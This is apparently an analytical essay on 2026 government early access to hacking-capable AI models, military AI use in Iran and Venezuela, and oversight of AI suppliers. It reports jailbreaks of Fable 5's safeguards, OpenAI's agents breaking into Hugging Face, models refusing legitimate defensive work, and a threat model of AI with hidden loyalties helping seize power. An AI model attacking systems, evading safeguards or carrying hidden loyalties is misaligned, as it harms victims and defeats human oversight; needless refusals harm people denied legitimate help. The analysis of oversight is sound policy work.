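On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a few trusted partners for cyber defence. Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block what looks like an attack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. This makes it harder to reach the model's dangerous abilities with a jailbreak, a prompt worded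 to get around the safeguards.

Such caution blocks many legitimate requests for each attack it stops, because attacks are rare. In an invented example, attackers send 100 of a million requests. A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else would stop 99 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate requests. Some of the people blocked may urgently need help. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the models refused, so Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model.

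### Who got Mythos

Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. It also gave access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered the whole group up to $100 million in free usage. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in the power, water and healthcare sectors (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In October the company replaced the single list with three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

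US agencies wanted Mythos too, although the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) explained that the Energy and Treasury departments help protect the electric grid and the financial system, and that Mythos could show them where companies and local governments were vulnerable. One administration official said Anthropic was using "fear tactics" and its "cyber weapon" to win friends in government, and that it was working.

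Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites two sources who said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using Mythos Preview. One said the model was also used more widely within the department. Neither the NSA nor the Pentagon confirmed this, and it is unclear what the agency did with the model. Most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws. The NSA may have done the same, since it helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. But it also spies on foreign networks, and an unrepaired flaw in widely used software is much more valuable to a spy agency than to a bank.

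#### A "national security moment" without a vendor

In May, Michael told a security conference that the government was treating Mythos as a "national security moment". According to MeriTalk, he also said Anthropic was "not going to be a vendor to the Department of War". He reconciled the two statements by saying Mythos belonged to "a different category". The government would use it to find and patch vulnerabilities and to learn what such models can do, he said, and would do the same with OpenAI's models.

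The distinction makes some sense. A commander who relies on Claude during an operation could be in trouble if Anthropic withheld the next version, whereas a flaw that Mythos helped repair stays repaired whatever the company does later. A government also has good reason to study a dangerous product whose maker it distrusts.

Michael's distinction is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's other claims about Anthropic. A model that scans a military network finds the network's weakest points, so the military must trust it a great deal, even if its maker never sees the results. If Anthropic were really likely to sabotage its own product, vulnerability scanning would be one of the worst jobs to give the model. The Pentagon's willingness to use Mythos suggests that it mainly objected to depending on Anthropic or to the company's terms, rather than to hidden dangers in the model. Representative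 Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned at the same event that a long conflict with Anthropic could become "a massive liability" for national security.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI took a similar approach in smaller steps. In May it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version of an existing model. *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos. In August the company released a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and expanded Daybreak, its programme for giving defenders such models.

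GPT-6 Astra required more caution. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had, making it the company's first model at that level. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

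- It can find and exploit zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it hadn't been asked about. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

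Those last results support the Critical label much better than a benchmark score, because they involve unknown flaws in protected systems. However, OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, and judged that its own safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI first gave the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It told reporters that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations. OpenAI then planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and the company warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

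In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try more than once, so OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone. It also uses classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because of the other safeguards, and because a trick that has failed once will often fail again.

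### What the British tests found

Companies have reasons to play down the danger of their models, but also to exaggerate it, since a model too powerful for the public sounds impressive. The best public check on Mythos came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that got early access to the preview. The institute has run the same kinds of hacking test since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes, so it could compare Mythos with older models on equal terms.

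The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly. Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result is weak evidence of how Mythos would perform against a well-guarded military network. It is more relevant to the many hospitals and town councils that are not well guarded.

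A month later the institute tested a newer version. It completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on the first simulation is weak evidence of progress by itself, because if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 37% of such comparisons. Solving the second simulation is better evidence.

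The institute also estimates how long models' hacking ability takes to double, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute cut this estimate from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether this was a lasting change in the trend or a single jump. These results predate Astra, but they make OpenAI's account of it more believable because an earlier OpenAI model was already ahead of the trend.

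They also undermine the accusation of "fear tactics", at least about whether the ability was real. Anthropic may well have used Mythos to win support, but a warning that helps the company can still be true.

### What governments can require

President Trump's main attempt to organise early access was Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register (2026) published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had postponed an earlier version, reportedly after technology executives objected, and SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) described the final text as narrower. It works in four steps:

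1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

Every step that involves a company is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. The 30 days come before release to trusted partners rather than the public. If a company gave a model to the NSA in March, to partners in April and to everyone in October, the government would have it seven months before the public.

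The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order sets no criteria for choosing partners. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it withheld the document, the tests' metrics and the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, but the reason for keeping the rules for choosing partners secret is much less clear.

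The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could also attract spies.

The Commerce Department has a separate testing centre, long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under voluntary agreements, it tests models before release for risks in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget and a tenth of what Anthropic set aside for free use of Mythos. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the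 White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Closer ties to the president might bring the centre money and attention, but they would also make it harder to publish findings that embarrassed the White House or a favoured company.

The British institute also depends on companies' cooperation and cannot order them to hand over a model or delay a release. Its advantage is that it publishes results, so a foreign ministry or a bank can learn from its tests without access to the model.

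SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord on 29 September, which deals with how the companies supervise themselves. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by that later date. Each company hires its own auditor, and the deadline for doing so is a month before the standards are due. None of these commitments gives the government early access to a model or lets it stop a release.

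| Arrangement | What the government gets | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' access before other partners, and a say in who they are | Nothing from developers |
| Commerce's testing centre | Access for tests before release | Nothing |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Early access and results it can publish | Nothing |
| White House accord | Promises of auditors, controls and board reviews | Nothing |
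| US export controls | No access to the model | An immediate halt to use by foreigners |

#### The order of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees (last row of the table). The order came by letter at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

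The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. For several days, the version with fewer safeguards was back in use while the safer public one remained unavailable. That was reasonable if the government trusted the users rather than the safeguards. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that the company said blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time.

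Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the order as probably based on a 2018 export law and unprecedented in breadth. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) it asked for a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts.

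The episode changes what "voluntary" means in practice, because a company deciding whether to show the NSA its next model knows that the government can switch that model off without warning. When the June restrictions ended, Anthropic promised to give officials more early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power. Few companies in that position would have offered less, but the order did not produce all of this, since some of it built on nearly two years of earlier cooperation.

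### Who gains from going first

Early access gives governments a chance to repair their systems before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If that is right, a few weeks' warning is valuable, provided officials use it well. A critic quoted in Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) asked what the government planned to do with a model it received 30 days early.

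Anthropic says that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching software flaws rather than finding them. An agency can fix its own code and settings, but it runs mostly on commercial software, which usually only the maker can repair. To defend itself, the agency has to tell the maker about a flaw, and the repair then protects every other user too. If it wants to use the flaw to attack a foreign network, it has to keep the flaw secret. Exclusive access is therefore more useful for attack than for defence, which is a good reason to ask how the NSA uses it.

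The executive order partly addresses this by creating a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. But the Treasury Department, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it in the next budget. Early access would be much more useful to everyone else if a rule required any agency that finds a flaw during the 30 days to report it to the maker by a fixed date, unless a body outside the agency approves a delay.

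Companies have several reasons to let governments go first. Official approval reassures other customers. Cyber defence also earns money. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards it as a critical revenue stream, and Anthropic planned to charge its Mythos partners $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. Early testing might also protect a company from blame if something goes wrong, but that protection is weak. Anthropic had worked with the US government on testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and this did not prevent the June order.

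Everyone outside the chosen group has to wait. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had given access to only about 200 organisations by June. Many of these partners maintain software that millions of others use, which makes the restriction less unfair than it sounds. A small hospital without access to Mythos still benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows. But nobody at Microsoft will check the hospital's badly configured server, and a small security firm without access will struggle to compete with partners such as CrowdStrike. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

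Allied governments can also lose access. Britain's intelligence services got Mythos through the AI Security Institute, which suggests that a respected testing body can help a country get early access. But the June order cut off foreign nationals, whether their countries were allies or adversaries, and US organisations got Mythos 5 back first. A foreign ministry that builds its cyber defence on an American model needs continued permission from both the company and the US government, so it should keep a second tool that neither can switch off.

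### Whether early access concentrates power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the most serious case against exclusive access in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument extends the worry about machine soldiers that always obey to the officials and engineers whose help a coup also needs. The paper describes three ways AI could help someone seize power illegally:

- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
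- People who build AI give it a hidden loyalty, which testers miss and which appears only after the military has deployed it.
- A few people in a company or government get exclusive use of abilities far beyond everyone else's, in hacking, persuasion, planning or weapons design, and use them to gain power step by step.

Restricted release matters mostly because it can give the executive branch exclusive use of the strongest models. Under the 2026 arrangements, one executive branch official decides which models count as dangerous, and the executive may use them before anyone else and helps choose who gets access next. Neither Congress nor the courts have a right to the same access. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days after the executive order, also tells agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff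 "without delay" and to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system the military depends on. The second requirement would make it harder for a company to sabotage the armed forces or turn their AI against the state, which Davidson and colleagues also fear, but it removes one of the few ways to stop a president who misuses the same system.

Defenders of state access can reply that today's models are nowhere near this powerful. Davidson and colleagues are writing about AI that surpasses people across a broad range of work. Mythos broke into a simulated network that nobody was guarding, and hacking alone does not put anyone in control of a country. A 30-day lead is also small. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, it improves by about 16% in a month but grows nearly sixfold in a year. The danger therefore depends heavily on how long exclusive access lasts, and the executive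 order does not limit how long trusted partners may have a model before the public does.

Another reply is that somebody has to hold dangerous technology, and an elected government is a better choice than a company's executives or any paying customer. States already control nuclear weapons for this reason. This is a strong argument against releasing Astra's full hacking abilities to everyone, but a weaker one for giving them to the executive branch alone. Democracies usually divide dangerous powers, for example by requiring a judge to approve a police search.

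NSPM-11 does forbid agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and it holds commanders responsible for compliance. The civil liberties group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC has a point about enforcement, because the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue and a president can replace it with another. Its limits would be least effective against a president who intended to break the law.

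The hardest objection to answer is that if China's government uses its best models immediately, a democracy that makes its own agencies wait could lose a conflict as a result. Davidson and colleagues would still let governments use advanced AI. They recommend that developers share their strongest systems with several independent parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. The Pentagon already uses several suppliers for its classified networks, mostly to avoid depending on one company.

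Giving Congress early access as well would cause little delay. When the NSA received a new model, a technical team working for Congress could receive it the same day, with its own secure computers and the right to see what the agency used the model for. This would give spies one more place from which to steal secrets or gain access to the model. That risk might reasonably outweigh the benefit if the model finds software flaws and the government gets it 30 days before other defenders. It would not outweigh the benefit if the model could replace large parts of an army's staff and the executive could keep it to itself for a year.

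## Overseeing military use after delivery

Once a model runs on a classified network, almost nobody outside the command that uses it can find out what the military does with it.

| | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Almost nothing (Anthropic), or possibly filter results and what its embedded engineers notice (OpenAI) | Withhold the next version or end the contract |
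| The command | Prompts, answers, orders and the results of strikes | Change procedures, retrain staff or stop using the tool |
| The inspector general | Most records, on request | Investigate and recommend, but not give orders |
| Congress | What the Pentagon reports, and what witnesses say | Pass laws, cut funding and demand documents |
| The public | Leaks, court records and published reports | Vote, sue and protest |

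The command sees the most, but it would also have to report its own mistakes. The inspector general, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, answers to both Congress and the defence secretary. US law lets the secretary stop an investigation that needs operational plans or intelligence, but the secretary must then give Congress the reasons.

In 2022, the Pentagon gave another office the job of overseeing responsible use of AI. That office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

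How much Congress learns depends partly on which party runs its committees, because generally only the majority can compel documents and testimony. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The evidence that Claude played a part in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro comes from unnamed sources and from the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic's reaction. Axios reported that the military used Claude both to prepare for the raid and during it, but could not establish what the model did. Claude might have translated intercepted messages or compared escape routes, and an overseer would ask different questions about each.

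The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's models in its bombing campaign in Iran, including for "target identification". This came after Hegseth's ban, but the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said people made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

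"Target identification" could mean that Claude picked a building out of thousands of reports, in which case a mistake could put a harmless building on the target list. It could also mean that Claude summarised the file on a building an analyst had already chosen, where a mistake could hide the reason to take it off the list.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what the public knows comes from Bloomberg's interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials.

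By their account, summarised in the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the site had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility. Walls separated the school from the compound by about 2017, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database. CNN reported that commanders also ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date, according to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026).

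Some officials told Bloomberg that staff at Central Command trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data, but said that users can come to expect more of a system than the contract requires.

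It is therefore unclear whether AI contributed to the deaths. Planners using paper files could have made the same mistake from the same records, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* lists other likely causes, including cuts to the staff who protect civilians and an order for an overwhelming opening assault. Officials may also find it convenient to blame software. If the officials' account is right, Maven probably contributed mainly by making people less careful. It is also unknown what part, if any, Claude or any other language model played, and Amodei has said that he does not know.

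### The Chinese ship

The role of AI is much clearer in another case from the same war, although the evidence again comes from anonymous sources. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes an intelligence report that wrongly claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely.

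Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Officers are used to trusting documents in that format, so the format probably made a chatbot's guess look like the work of several careful people.

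CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. One source said such errors had happened before in the intelligence agencies, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Several sources said young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough.

### How far a company can check its own limits

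Anthropic could not have discovered any of this from its own systems, because it cannot read prompts on the Pentagon's networks. It can test whether Claude tends to help with a forbidden task, but it cannot see whether anyone has asked for one, so it can honestly say only that it has not heard of a violation. Even if it could read every prompt, Anthropic might not be able to tell whether the military had broken the ban on lethal autonomous warfare. An attack is not autonomous on paper if an officer approves every target that Maven proposes, but the approval means very little if the officer spends five seconds on each one. The evidence of how quickly the officer approved them is in Maven's records, which belong to the government.

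OpenAI is in a better position to oversee military use because it runs the filters around its model and can place engineers with combatant commands. The extent of its formal oversight is unclear because the government redacted that section of the contract. An engineer with a security clearance may notice misuse but cannot legally describe it to colleagues without clearance, who may include the people who decide whether to enforce the contract. To enforce its limits, a company therefore needs cleared engineers and at least one cleared executive with the authority to act.

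### Why a person's approval may not be enough

People catch a machine's mistakes only if they have different information or reason differently, and have time to disagree. In a hypothetical example, a system proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong. Officers who check every target against independent sources might catch 18 and let two through. If they trust the system, they might catch only six and let 14 through. If they check against the same outdated database the system used, they may catch almost none, however careful they are.

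Time was also short in Iran, where the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If ten teams had divided 1,000 targets among themselves and worked around the clock, they would have had about 14 minutes to check each one. Planners probably prepared many of the targets long before the war, but the sites could have changed, so a last check still mattered.

Experiments suggest that knowing a little about AI may make people trust it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too heavily, and this overreliance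 levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves and how competent the adviser was said to be.

The participants were members of the public and nobody's life was at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller among trained officers. But the pattern fits what CNN's sources said about young analysts, who often use chatbots and may know little about how the tools fail. A short course on writing prompts could increase staff's confidence more than it improves their judgment. Showing them mistakes the tool has made on their own work would probably help more.

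*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to a targeting decision. People judged whether images showed enemies or civilians, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their answers, which made them much less accurate. The images were deliberately hard to judge, so deferring to advice was not foolish in itself, but people gave up their own judgments for advice that was random.

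A ministry can reduce this problem by having officers record their own judgment before they see the system's. It could also require them to open a recent image of each possible target from outside the system and record the image's date. This takes a few minutes per target, but it might have revealed the football field in Minab. Palantir has since built tools that review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These tools should help, but staff who already expected Maven to catch old data may now check even less themselves.

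### Logs, company staff, audits and incident reports

A useful log records the model version, the prompt, the documents the model used, its answer, who approved the result and how long they took. If the analyst used a government chatbot, a log would show where the claim about the ship's cargo came from. If the analyst used a commercial chatbot on a private account, the military may have no record. In Minab, a log could show whether anyone opened the satellite images. It would not show the analyst's 2019 note if the system never searched where the note was stored, so investigators also need to search for what the system missed.

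A command could alter an embarrassing log, but a fairly simple method can detect this. Each night, software calculates a short code from the day's entries and sends it to the inspector general. The code reveals nothing about operations, but changing even one character in the log would produce a different code. This protects entries after they are made, but it does not stop someone from working outside the system.

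Company staff with clearances understand the product and can correct users' expectations on the spot. An engineer who heard officers say that Maven would detect old intelligence could have told them that it might not. In the case of the ship, an engineer would have helped only if the analyst had asked. Reporting misuse is also risky for employees, because their company could lose a contract and they could lose their clearance if they reveal too much. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes a bill from Senator Adam Schiff that would create confidential and anonymous channels for personnel to report the misuse of AI. These channels would be much more useful to overseers if contractors' staff could also use them.

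Auditors who work for neither the command nor the supplier can examine a sample of the logs. A random sample of 300 would probably reveal a problem that affects 1% of approvals, but it would almost certainly miss rarer abuses. If ten in a million requests were for lists of protesters, the sample would have only a 0.3% chance of including one. So auditors also need to search for particular words, users and types of data.

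Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked in September for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to both the Minab and ship cases, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They also want any similar cases that are not yet public investigated. This is sensible, since it is hard to tell from two known failures how many there were.

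Incident reporting would have been the most useful tool after the near miss with the ship. Other analysts could have made the same mistake the next day, and a warning to every command within a few days might have prevented a repeat. Instead, the public learned about the incident months later from leaks. The command would have had to report it, because the chatbot's maker may never have known about it.

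### What Congress has proposed

The main bill on incident reporting, S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, covers suppliers rather than military commands. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* reports that it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law.

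It would apply to companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did. It would probably cover Palantir as well as the model developers. But if only committed money counts towards the $100 million, a company whose contract has a $200 million ceiling but few orders might not be covered.

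The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, sets out the main duties:

- Suppliers disclose their security measures, who has access to model weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked.
- They certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete.
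- They report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery.
- They report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem is material.

The supplier would have 72 hours to give notice of a theft, and the defence secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees, so Congress could hear of the theft up to ten days after the supplier discovered it.

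The bill would be most useful for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But the seven-day limit starts only when the company realises a problem is material, and OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks before they investigated fully. A company that is slow to investigate could therefore report late without breaking the law. The bill would have done less about Minab, where the known errors were in government data and procedures, or about the ship, unless the chatbot's maker had somehow heard of it.

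Schiff's bill, the HALO Act, comes closer to covering those cases. It would require the Pentagon to keep records of how it selected targets and made decisions so that others could review them after an attack. But the bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI, so it may not apply to Maven, which proposes targets but doesn't fire. Congress could remove the doubt by naming targeting software in the text.

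#### The defence authorisation acts

Congress also sets Pentagon policy through an annual defence authorisation act. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, note that the House and Senate committees' versions for the 2026 financial year both called for AI governance frameworks and teams to manage, assess and oversee models. The act became law in December 2025 and kept a team to assess and oversee models. A central team could find out which models each command uses, but it would need access to logs to know how people use them.

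Cooper and Burke's (2026) *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* notes that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee have each passed a version of the 2027 act, but negotiators still had to agree on a final text in mid-November. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report on the Minab school strike within 30 days of its completion. The Senate version also seeks the release of that report and of other investigations into civilian harm, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

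Under the House wording, the Pentagon can put off the 30-day deadline indefinitely by not declaring the report complete. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been almost complete for months, while the Pentagon said in October that it was continuing. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be much harder to avoid. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate version already restricts some officials' travel until they meet other requirements. Congress could use the same penalty here.

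### Secrecy and speed

The military has good reasons to resist outside review. Every reviewer who can read a headquarters' prompts is another person a foreign spy could recruit. Staff who expect lawyers to study each question may stop using a helpful tool, or switch to one that keeps no records. In a fast operation, waiting for an outsider could get people killed. Annett and Giordano, who work at the National Defense University, argue that commanders should remain responsible for decisions influenced by AI. If a company or auditor had to agree to each use, it would be harder to say who was to blame for a bad one.

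The supplier also has a legal reason to stay out of operations. The appeals court that upheld Anthropic's designation agreed with the Pentagon that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations, The Vanguard USA reports. According to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, the majority said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a company that tried to supervise its customer could be designated even if its intentions were good.

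These arguments are strong against live supervision by a company but much weaker against later review by people inside the government. A small team under the inspector general could read the logs in a secure room once an operation ended. At two hours per case, reviewing 300 strikes would take 600 hours, or about 15 weeks for one person, and would not delay any strikes. The team could give the full findings to the armed services committees and publish a shorter version that leaves out sources and methods. Covert operations and continuing cyber campaigns may justify a longer delay before review, but an official outside the command should have to approve the delay and set an end date.

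The case for delaying the Minab report further is weak. Iran already knows what hit the school, and the Pentagon could remove details of its sensors and databases before publication. People who spoke to Bloomberg said Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, although officials had not settled the date. An election is not an operational reason for secrecy. Meanwhile, other commands that use Maven may not know everything the investigators learned about how it was used.

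## Ending or replacing a supplier

A ministry that no longer wants a supplier can usually stop ordering, let the contract run out or end it early. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch from Claude if it preferred another vendor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon instead used two laws on sabotage and other tampering with government technology. Two courts have reached opposite results on whether it could do so.

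### Four bans in a week

The government issued four separate bans on Anthropic between 27 February and 4 March 2026, and each one bound different people.

| Ban | Who it bound | What they could not do | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump's post of 27 February | All federal agencies | Use Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out | The California court found it unlawful and barred agencies that had followed it from doing so |
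| Hegseth's post of the same day | Every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military | Do any business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence | Struck down in California, where the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Companies supplying the Pentagon's national security systems | Provide Anthropic's products for those systems | Struck down in California |
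| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Use Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems or to carry out Pentagon contracts | In force |

In 2010 Congress passed what became section 3252 because it worried that a global technology industry left the military's networks open to attack. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise subvert it. Such systems include those used to gather intelligence, command forces or operate weapons. The defence secretary can skip the usual procedure for banning a contractor, but must first consult officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which less intrusive measures the department considered.

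Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines supply-chain risk more broadly. The threat can come from "any person", who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. An agency can use this law to exclude a company both as a direct supplier and as a subcontractor.

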